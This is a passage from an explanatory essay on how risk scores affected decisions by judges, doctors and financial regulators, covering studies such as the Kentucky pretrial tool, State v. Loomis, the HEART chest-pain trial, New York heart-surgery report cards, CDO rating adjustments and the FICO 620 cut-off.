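In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence a hypothetical offender. They varied only whether he was relatively affluent or poor and whether the file included risk information. The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent offender and more likely to lock up the poor one.

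The researchers suggest that judges normally see poor offenders as less to blame, but that risk information turns their attention to future crime, which poverty seems to make more likely. This fits the Virginia evidence on age, since youth also reduces blame and raises risk. It is also compatible with the Texas result, in which poor people gained most, because the Texas policy encouraged release without payment, while the judges in the experiment chose between probation, jail and prison for someone already convicted.

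Racial disparities can also grow when judges depart from recommendations unevenly. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to ignore release recommendations for Black defendants. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one in sentence length. Disparities did increase in the courts where the scores influenced sentences most.

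In the Dane County trial, the effect of the PSA did not differ substantially by race. The early analysis suggested that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Only about 400 of the 1,891 people were women, so this result could be due to chance.

### Why the effects differ and fade

The simplest difference between places is how far the recommendations were from what judges already did. About 90% of cases in Kentucky qualified for a lenient recommendation, though judges had been lenient in only 32%. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Utah's tool also recommended release far more often than judges ordered it. Release without cash became more common in both states. Dane County's officials were already more lenient than the tool, and their overall release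 rate didn't change. Choosing the cut-off can therefore matter more than improving the prediction.

Judges could also easily ignore the recommendations. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a case in which a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In a national survey cited in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), however, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. The two figures come from different courts, but the gap between them is a reason to prefer records of decisions to judges' own accounts.

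Those accounts are more useful for understanding what judges want from a score. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Hearings most commonly lasted about five minutes. Judges had to get through the caseload and protect the public while imposing as few restrictions as possible, and they faced criticism if a release went wrong. He found that they used risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased these pressures.

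Albright describes judges using recommendations as cover for leniency, while Esthappan describes them using scores as cover for severity. Both accounts are plausible, because a judge can cite a score when it supports her decision and leave it out when it doesn't. Virginia provides another example of leniency. Average sentences for sex offenders fell there after the introduction of a risk tool that authorised only longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political protection for lighter sentences. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender whose crimes featured in political advertisements in the 1980s.

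Political pressure can also lead judges to depart from a score. Esthappan cites research in which judges were more likely to be harsher than the score suggested after someone released locally was arrested for a violent crime in an unrelated case. A score's influence could therefore change over time as this pressure rises and falls.

Judges' use of the scores probably declined for several reasons. Drawing on Stevenson's study, Esthappan attributes the rise and decline in Kentucky to support from court administrators that later waned. Stevenson and Doleac take the decline in Virginia as a sign that judges didn't find the scores useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see declining use as evidence against the fear that judges will come to rely too much on algorithms. That seems right for these tools, which were only moderately accurate and often disagreed with the judge, but judges might find it harder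 to ignore a tool that was usually right.

### State v. Loomis and the objection to secret scores

Defendants have also argued that a court shouldn't use a score the defendant can't examine. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the report prepared for his sentencing included high risk scores from COMPAS. He challenged the sentence as a violation of his right to due process, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the case, *State v. Loomis*, in 2016.

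Loomis objected mainly to the secrecy of COMPAS. The company that sold it treated its method as a trade secret, so he could check the facts that went into his score but not how the formula weighted them. He therefore couldn't show that the score was wrong. He also argued that a score based on how groups of offenders behave denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

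The court rejected the challenge but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also contain a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including its secret method and its reliance on group data.

One reply to Loomis is that a judge's reasoning is opaque too, perhaps even to the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite an experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of participants. Unaided judgement has had due-process problems too. In the Harris County case, a federal appeals court agreed that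 the cash-bail system violated due process, because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

This is a good answer to the claim that scores are uniquely opaque, but a weak reason to keep a formula secret. A judge has to give reasons in open court, where a lawyer can dispute them and an appeal court can review them, even if they don't fully explain the decision. A company could make its formula just as open to challenge by publishing it, as the makers of the PSA do. Secrecy probably doesn't add much accuracy either. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that its formula is close to a simple weighted sum, and the evidence that more complex methods predict crime better is mixed.

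The court's limits are hard to enforce in a single case. A judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, and a defendant can't rerun the hearing without the score to see whether the result changes. Albright could detect the effect of Kentucky's recommendation only by comparing thousands of decisions.

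## What happened when doctors and hospitals were given scores?

Doctors and hospitals often changed what they did after receiving scores, but the evidence that patients' health improved is much weaker. Doctors prescribed more drugs when they had scores for patients' risk of heart disease, but researchers did not detect a fall in heart attacks. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing ratings of heart surgery, surgeons operated on healthier patients, and one large study found that sicker patients did worse.

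### Testing a score and testing its effect

*Validation* compares a score's predictions with what happened to patients, preferably patients whose data was not used to develop it. An *impact study* compares patients whose doctors had the score with similar patients whose doctors did not. The 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, was a validation, so it couldn't show whether the model improved care.

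Researchers can often validate a score from old records. An impact study needs hospitals that will work both with and without the score, and the effect shrinks at every step between the score and the patient. Suppose a warning score picks out 70% of patients who are about to deteriorate. Staff had not already noticed 40% of those, they act on half of the remaining alerts, and acting saves 10 of every 100 patients treated. The score then saves

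0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.014,

or 1.4 of every 100 deteriorating patients. If 20 in 100 would otherwise die, the trial has to tell a death rate of 20% from one of 18.6%. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the average death rate and d is the difference. Here it gives about 13,000 deteriorating patients per group, and a trial that randomises whole hospitals needs more.

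*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of machine-learning alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only three went beyond the alert's accuracy to examine patients' outcomes or care.

### A chest pain score in nine Dutch hospitals

About three quarters of people who go to an emergency department with chest pain have no underlying heart problem (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013, *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*). Testing everyone with chest pain is expensive, but a doctor who sends the wrong person home may miss a heart attack. The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five things: the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

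The score's creators chose its items by expert opinion instead of fitting them to data, yet the score predicted well. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* reports an AUC of 0.90 in early validation. Within six weeks, 0.9% of patients with 0 to 3 points died, had a heart attack or needed a procedure on their coronary arteries, compared with 12% of those with 4 to 6 points and 65% of those with 7 to 10.

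Poldervaart and her colleagues then tested the score's impact in a *stepped-wedge* trial. Every hospital starts with usual care, and the hospitals switch to the score one after another in random order until all of them use it. Doctors therefore don't have to use the score for one patient and ignore it for the next. But patients treated with the score arrive later in the trial, on average, than those treated without it, so the analysis has to allow for any general improvement in care over that time.

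*Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that the trial included 3,648 patients at nine hospitals, about half treated using the score and half given usual care. The rate of major cardiac events within six weeks was 1.3 percentage points lower with the score. *The need to balance merits and limitations from different disciplines* says the researchers had set out to show that events would be about as common with the score as under usual care. The result is therefore better evidence that the score is safe than that it prevents heart attacks.

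Using the score did not clearly produce the hoped-for savings. Hospitals didn't discharge significantly more patients early, and the researchers noted that doctors hesitated to skip admission and tests for patients with low scores. One reason may be that up to 4 of the 10 points come from the doctor's own reading of the history and the ECG, so she may learn little new from the total.

Her hesitation may also have been reasonable. In the trial, 2.0% of low-scoring patients had a major cardiac event within six weeks, more than twice the rate in the early validation. A doctor who would send someone home at a 1% risk but not at 2% would follow the score if she relied on the validation rate, but overrule it if she relied on the trial rate.

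### More prescriptions, but no clear fall in heart attacks

Family doctors use a different kind of score to estimate a healthy person's risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. Studziński, Tomasik and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of using cardiovascular risk scoring in routine risk assessment*, separated four possible effects of using such a score: changes in prescribing, changes in risk factors such as blood pressure, changes in patients' eventual health, and adverse effects. Researchers can detect a change in prescribing within months, but they have to wait years for heart attacks to accumulate.

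Kunal Karmali and colleagues pooled randomised trials of these scores in a 2017 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Doctors started or increased drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure more often when they had a score, and patients' cholesterol and blood pressure fell slightly. Cardiovascular events were about equally common with and without the score, though the evidence was of low quality.

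These findings are compatible with a small benefit. Suppose a score leads doctors to prescribe a statin to five more patients in every 100. If each of those five has a 10% risk of a heart attack over ten years and the drug cuts that risk by a quarter, the score prevents 5 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.125 heart attacks per 100 patients over the decade. In a one-year trial, that is about one heart attack prevented for every 8,000 patients given a score, which is too small an effect for almost any trial to detect.

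Many trials give doctors training or reminders along with the score, which makes it hard to know what caused a change. *Impact of provision of cardiovascular disease risk estimates* avoids this problem by including only studies in which the risk estimate was the only difference between the groups or the only thing introduced.

### Alerts for patients who are getting worse

Hospital early warning scores seem easier to act on and evaluate, since staff can respond within hours and researchers soon know the outcome. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, still found mixed evidence on whether they reduce deaths. One meta-analysis reported fewer unexpected deaths in hospital, but its evidence came mostly from non-randomised studies. Randomised evidence showed no clear reduction in unplanned admissions to intensive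 care, though this result is hard to interpret because good alerts might keep some patients out of intensive care and send others there sooner.

The most impressive results for AI sepsis alerts come from comparisons that are easy to misread. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, also from 2026, describes a study in which deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts staff confirmed later or not at all. Staff probably respond faster on well-staffed shifts and to patients who are obviously infected, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert. Another study found a 17% relative reduction in deaths after a hospital introduced a sepsis model. It compared actual deaths with a forecast of deaths without the model, which is more convincing but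 depends on the forecast.

A randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand measured how quickly sepsis patients received antibiotics. With a machine-learning alert, 68% received them within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. The alert therefore sped up treatment for perhaps one patient in 12, and only those patients could have benefited from earlier antibiotics.

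The evidence on survival is better for a much simpler alert. In a large stepped-wedge trial in Saudi Arabia, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues found that fewer patients died in hospital after wards began using an electronic alert based on three routine signs. More sophisticated prediction may matter less than whether staff notice an alert and respond to it.

### What a cut-off does to treatment

Hospitals classify a newborn who weighs less than 1,500 grams as having "very low birth weight", and many use this category to decide how much care to give. The category uses one measurement instead of several, but it works like any other threshold.

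Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating marginal returns to medical care*, used regression discontinuity to compare American babies just above and just below a birth-weight cutoff. Hospital costs averaged $40,000 just above the cutoff and were about $4,000 higher just below it. Lighter babies normally die more often, but first-year mortality was 5.5% just above the cutoff and about one percentage point lower just below it. The extra care appeared to save lives, which would mean that babies just above the cutoff were missing care that would have helped them.

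Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, objected that hospitals with cheaper scales round birth weights more, and that these hospitals tend to serve poorer families, whose babies are less healthy on average. Rounded weights of 1,500 grams and 53 ounces (about 1,503 grams) both fall just above the line.

Suppose that, near the line, 5% of precisely weighed babies die and 8% of those with rounded weights die. If a third of the babies just above the line have rounded weights and none of those just below do, mortality will be 6% above the line and 5% below it, even if the label has no effect.

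Barreca and colleagues tested this idea by setting the cut-off at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, using four measures of infant mortality. In their narrowest comparison, all 84 estimates suggested that babies were better off just below the cut-off, although most of those cut-offs meant nothing to doctors. When they excluded babies whose weights were round numbers of grams or whole ounces, the effect at 1,500 grams was close to zero.

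The published version of the criticism, by Barreca, Guldi and colleagues, was more cautious. *Saving Babies?* (2011) concluded that the result was highly sensitive to whether babies very close to 1,500 grams were included, which weakened confidence in it. The original researchers replied that the estimated benefit was smaller without those babies but still large. At lower-quality hospitals, where they had found most of the effect, the estimates were similar with or without those babies.

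Evidence from other countries supports the original finding. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013) found in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* that babies in Chile and Norway who received extra care because of the same kind of cut-off had lower mortality and later did better at school. The size of the American effect is still uncertain because it depends on which babies the analyst leaves out.

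### Why NICE advises against risk scores after self-harm

Staff can also use a cut-off to decide who gets no care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, published the guideline *Self-harm* in 2022. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE advises staff not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NICE also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

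One reason is that suicide is rare even among people at raised risk. A tool's *positive predictive value* is the share of people it flags who go on to have the outcome:

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

Here p is the share of all patients who have the outcome, s is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, and c is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unflagged. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients will die by suicide within the period, and s and c are both 80%, which would be respectable for such a tool.

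| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die by suicide | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 80 / 2,060, or about 4%. Real tools do about as badly. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which urged its recipients to follow the guideline, put the value for suicide risk tools below 5%. This means that more than 95% of the people flagged do not die by suicide. It doesn't quite mean that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time, as the letter states, because that also depends on the patients they don't flag. The imaginary tool in the table classifies 80% of all patients correctly.

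A low predictive value doesn't by itself rule out acting on a flag, either. If missing a death is 99 times as bad as giving someone unnecessary care, care is justified above a 1% risk, and flagged patients have a 4% risk. But unflagged patients, whose risk is only about 0.25%, account for 20 of the 100 deaths, and a service that reserved its care for flagged patients would turn all 20 away.

The predictive value also depends heavily on the outcome. Repeated self-harm is far more common than suicide. If 20% of patients harmed themselves again, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of 50%. Rarity is therefore a better argument for NICE's advice on suicide than for its advice on repeated self-harm. A better objection to using the scales for repeated self-harm is that they add little to what staff already know. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories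 and tools should not be used* describes a study at several hospitals in which most scales did no better than the ratings of clinicians or of patients themselves, and some did considerably worse.

NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) found no study that compared patients assessed with a risk tool and patients assessed without one. The two British cohort studies it included, with 7,612 people and 3,491 hospital visits, compared assessments by different kinds of staff. With little evidence of the tools' effects, the committee relied mainly on its own experience. Its members had seen services refuse treatment to people who were not rated "high" risk, and they worried that a fixed label would lead staff to miss a change in someone's safety.

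The committee accepted that some clinicians find the tools useful alongside a full assessment, but judged that the harms outweighed this benefit. It recommended that staff look at each person's needs and safety instead of using the tools, and that mental health professionals summarise the risks in an account that informs a care plan. This is sensible where services use scores to ration care. It is still unclear whether patients do better without the scores. The committee decided not to call for research on this because it thought new evidence was unlikely to affect practice.

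### Public ratings of heart surgery

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of patients who had coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted these report cards for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took on hard cases would not look worse. But a surgeon can see signs of frailty that no database records, and turning away patients who show them improves the surgeon's rating.

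Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 moderately ill patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10% die. Her death rate is 3.6%. If she turns away ten of the very ill patients, it falls to about 2.9%, although she operates no better. If those ten have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, two of them are expected to die instead of one. Her death rate improves even though expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.6. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure used as a target tends to become a worse measure.

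*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Of the cardiologists who referred patients to them, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill people. Other surveys found that report cards had little effect on decisions.

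Earlier studies of New York's records had instead concluded that deaths after bypass surgery fell dramatically. Dranove and colleagues pointed out that these studies looked only at people who had the operation, and surgeons could choose those people. They therefore followed older Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little say in who belongs to that group.

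A study compared changes among heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states, measuring illness by each patient's hospital spending in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed among those elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were evidently operating on healthier people, even though the population as a whole had not become healthier.

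The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. The increase was entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before, and they gained little from the extra surgery. Among patients who had been in hospital, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also became more common. Deaths in this group rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

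When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, they too found that the death rate had fallen by about one percentage point. The same report cards therefore looked like a success or a failure depending on whether the study counted patients who did not have the surgery.

The report cards had some good effects. Very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Earlier research found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones gained business. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run benefits could be large.

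Only two states published such ratings, so some other local change in cardiac care could also be mistaken for their effect. When the researchers compared those states only with neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

Surgeons seem to select patients because their ratings are public. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke also found selection when report cards were public. Keeping the ratings private would have a drawback, because the same research found that quality also improved only when they were published.

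## What happened when financial rules and investors relied on ratings?

Banks, insurers and investment funds buy bonds partly based on their credit ratings, and for decades the law pushed them to do so. These rules lowered borrowing costs for companies with good ratings, even when the ratings contained no new information for investors. The rules also gave sellers of mortgage securities a reason to design products that would only just earn the top rating.

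### What a credit rating means

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The grades AAA, AA, A and BBB count as *investment grade*, and anything from BB down is speculative, or "junk". Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches.

Among the main rating agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch rate the probability of default, while Moody's rates the expected loss (Griffin and Tang, 2009, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*). Suppose one bond has a 2% chance of default and its owner would then lose 80% of the money, while another has a 3% chance and its owner would lose 20%. The first bond is less likely to default, but the second has the smaller expected loss, at 0.6% compared with 1.6%. S&P and Moody's could therefore rank these bonds differently without either making a mistake.

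Investors originally paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid, so anyone can see the rating for free. But the agency then earns its money from the companies it judges, and a company that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire a different one.

American regulators gave credit ratings legal force in stages. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds and decided which agencies' ratings counted. Later rules used ratings to limit what money-market funds could hold.

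Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before a bank's depositors lose anything. Under a rule that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, a mortgage security rated AAA or AA had a risk weight of 20%, and banks generally needed capital of 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank holding $100 million of these securities therefore needed

$100 million × 0.20 × 0.08 = $1.6 million.

The same amount of BBB securities had a weight of 100% and required $8 million in capital, while ordinary home loans had a weight of 50% and required $4 million. A bank could therefore more than halve its required capital by selling its mortgages and buying AAA securities made from similar mortgages.

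### Does the law add anything to the information?

Investors might pay more for a highly rated bond because they trust the agency or because the rules favour the bond. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, studied a case that separates these two reasons. In February 2003 the SEC certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), for use in its investment rules. The certification gave legal force to ratings that DBRS had already been publishing and investors could already see.

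After certification, bond yields moved in the direction of the DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one notch higher than the other agencies' ratings lowered a company's cost of borrowing by 0.39 percentage points, or $1.95 million a year on $500 million of debt.

The effect on yields came from cases where DBRS's rating was better than the others. This fits the way many rules combine ratings. American insurance regulators, for example, took the lower of two ratings but the middle of three. If certification had instead convinced investors that DBRS was a better agency than they had thought, its bad ratings should have raised yields as much as its good ones lowered them.

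Suppose a bond has ratings of BBB− and BB+, so it legally counts as BB+, which is junk. If DBRS adds a BBB−, the middle rating becomes BBB− and the bond is investment grade. If DBRS adds a BB instead, the middle rating is still BB+. Under this rule, a third rating can raise a bond's legal rating but can't lower it. Kisgen and Strahan also found larger effects near the line between investment grade and junk, where a notch matters most legally.

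### How mortgages became AAA securities

*Securitisation* turns loans into bonds. A lender sells a pool of mortgages to a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors and uses the borrowers' monthly payments to repay those investors. The company divides the bonds into *tranches*, which take losses in a fixed order. Here is how losses on an imaginary $100 million pool would fall on three tranches:

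| Loss on the pool | Bottom tranche ($5 million) | Middle tranche ($15 million) | Top tranche ($80 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | None | None |
| $12 million | $5 million | $7 million | None |
| $25 million | $5 million | $15 million | $5 million |

To rate the tranches, an analyst makes assumptions about how likely each loan is to default, how much the lender would recover and how correlated defaults are. A computer then simulates many possible outcomes. If losses exceed 20% of the pool no more often than the agency allows for an AAA bond, the top 80% can be rated AAA, even if no single mortgage is nearly that safe.

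A bond's estimated risk can depend heavily on how often loans are assumed to default together. Suppose a bond loses money only if two loans both default, and each loan has a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the bond's risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the loans always default together, the risk is 5%, twenty times as high.

A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of bonds or other debts. Many CDOs bought the middle tranches of mortgage securities and turned most of them into new AAA bonds. This works only if the underlying mortgages don't all default at once, but a national fall in house prices affects all of them. CDOs began to suffer large losses in mid-2007, and the agencies downgraded formerly AAA tranches in large numbers in 2008 and 2009.

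Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) point out that a CDO contains hundreds of assets and takes a sophisticated model to value, so investors, with little else to judge it by, focused on the rating. The banks that put CDOs together, however, had free access to the agencies' rating software and could adjust a deal until it passed before they asked for a rating. They often could not sell the bonds unless each tranche got the grade they had promised.

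### Adjustments outside the model

Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using one agency's records. They built a simple simulation to estimate the size of each CDO's AAA tranche, and its results correlated at 0.82 with those of the agency's model, which suggests that the model was fairly ordinary. But the model's AAA share correlated at only 0.49 with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

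The gap came from adjustments the agency made after running the model. They were favourable in 84% of deals, and on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA. The deals that did worst in the model gained most. In the lowest fifth of deals, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points, for a total of 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero.

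Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to override its own model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not account for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which suggests that the analysts weren't adding useful knowledge that the model lacked.

The agency also applied its own standard loosely. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its published default standard for AAA, and about nine in ten met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB without the adjustments and with the proper standard. They estimate the difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 deals. The published article, Griffin and Tang (2012), also concludes that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. These records come from one agency,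 so they don't show how often its competitors did the same.

### Shopping for a rating

In *rating shopping*, an issuer asks several agencies for ratings and pays to publish only the favourable ones. This can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

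Agencies can also loosen their own standards to win business, which researchers call *catering*. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares shopping and catering as explanations for CDO ratings. Investors paid extra for tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with a single AAA rating. If shopping were the whole problem, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because an issuer that showed only one rating might have been hiding a worse opinion from the other agency.

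The agencies' assumptions about a deal often differed considerably, yet they usually rated a tranche of exactly the same size AAA. They also adjusted their results upwards when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This looks much more like catering, where agencies loosen ratings to win business, than shopping, where issuers choose the most favorable rating. It suggests that requiring a second opinion is a weak safeguard when the second agency wants the same customer.

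### Goodhart's law in lending

Goodhart's law, which the report cards on heart surgery illustrated, comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. One example is a bank adjusting a CDO until the rating software gives it an AAA. People can also weaken a measure without manipulating it, by neglecting what it leaves out.

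This seems to have happened to credit scores. The most common one in the United States, the FICO score, summarises a person's borrowing record and contains nothing about income or assets. A lender who will keep a loan for 30 years has good reason to ask about the borrower's job as well, but a lender who plans to sell the loan has less reason, because the investors who buy it see only the score and a few other recorded facts.

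In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig studied subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rates they charged depended more on recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score. A default model fitted to the earlier years predicted too few defaults in the later ones, especially for borrowers with low scores or little paperwork, about whom lenders could have learned the most by asking questions.

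### The credit-score cut-off of 620

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) used a sharper test of whether selling loans made lenders careless. The paper argued that investors were more willing to buy loans made to borrowers with FICO scores of at least 620. A lender could therefore expect a loan to a borrower with a score of 621 to be easier to sell than a loan to one with 619, although the two borrowers would be almost equally risky.

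Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home loans that lenders had securitised between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below. The loans just above the line should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years, by roughly half a percentage point to one point, compared with an average default rate of 5%. The researchers concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

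Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer another explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most American mortgages, had told lenders to check borrowers differently on either side of certain credit scores. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked for a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Lenders could still sell loans below 620 to both companies. The companies also built the cut-offs into their underwriting software, which lenders used even for loans they kept or sold to others.

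Such an instruction can make sense because a check has a fixed cost. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and catches half of the borrowers who would default, and each default it prevents saves $50,000. If q is the probability of default, checking pays when

q × 0.5 × $50,000 > $1,000,

or when q is above 4%. Just below the corresponding score, lenders check everyone and the default rate falls to about 2%. Just above it they don't check, and the default rate stays near 4%. Defaults therefore jump at the line even if the lender keeps every loan.

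The two explanations imply different patterns in the share of loans that lenders sell. If easier sales caused the careless checks, that share should jump at 620. Keys and colleagues had shown a jump in the number of securitised loans, but that could happen even if the share stayed the same. If lenders sell 90 of 100 loans made at 619 and 180 of 200 made at 620, the number sold doubles but the share stays at 90%.

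Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders had kept. They looked separately at loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and at larger "jumbo" loans, which only private investors bought. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, for loans made between 2003 and 2007.

| Loans and cut-off | Jump in default rate | Jump in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loans, 620 | 3.3 | −0.6 |
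| Smaller loans, 660 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo loans, 620 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Jumbo loans, 660 | 3.2 | Not significant |

Defaults jumped at every cut-off, but the share of loans sold hardly changed, apart from a small rise for jumbo loans at 620. Lenders also kept using the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying mortgages.

Keys and colleagues reply that the jumps at 620 shrank when New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending, which they say made loans harder to sell, and returned after the laws' repeal. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the laws restricted risky lending directly and that they can find no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

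The other reply is that the analysis mixes two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors might buy. But 18% of the smaller loans belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets were not really separate. In a later paper that included loans held by banks, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still found effects among subprime loans with little documentation, both from the share of loans sold and from how long they took to sell. Studying only these loans is also a problem, because deciding how much paperwork to demand is part of checking a borrower, and the share of loans with little documentation itself jumps at 620.

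Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the cut-off. If lenders had separate instructions to relax their checks at the same score, a jump in both sales and defaults there doesn't show that the sales caused the defaults. A better test would need a score at which loans became easier to sell while the instructions for checking borrowers stayed the same. Securitisation may still have weakened lending in general, as the study by Rajan and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, suggests.

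### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the crisis, Congress tried to remove the legal force of credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace every reference to ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. A bank must now judge for itself whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to repay. Regulators also replaced ratings with a formula for setting the capital that banks hold against securitised loans, based partly on the tranche's position in the order of losses and the share of loans already in trouble.

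The clearest evidence on replacing ratings comes from insurance. In 2009, state regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for home-mortgage securities and hired an outside firm to estimate the losses instead. The economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that the new system removed the buffer against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and they bought a larger share of new, risky issues. The change removed the rating agencies' conflict of interest, but insurers still bought securities that required little capital under the rules.

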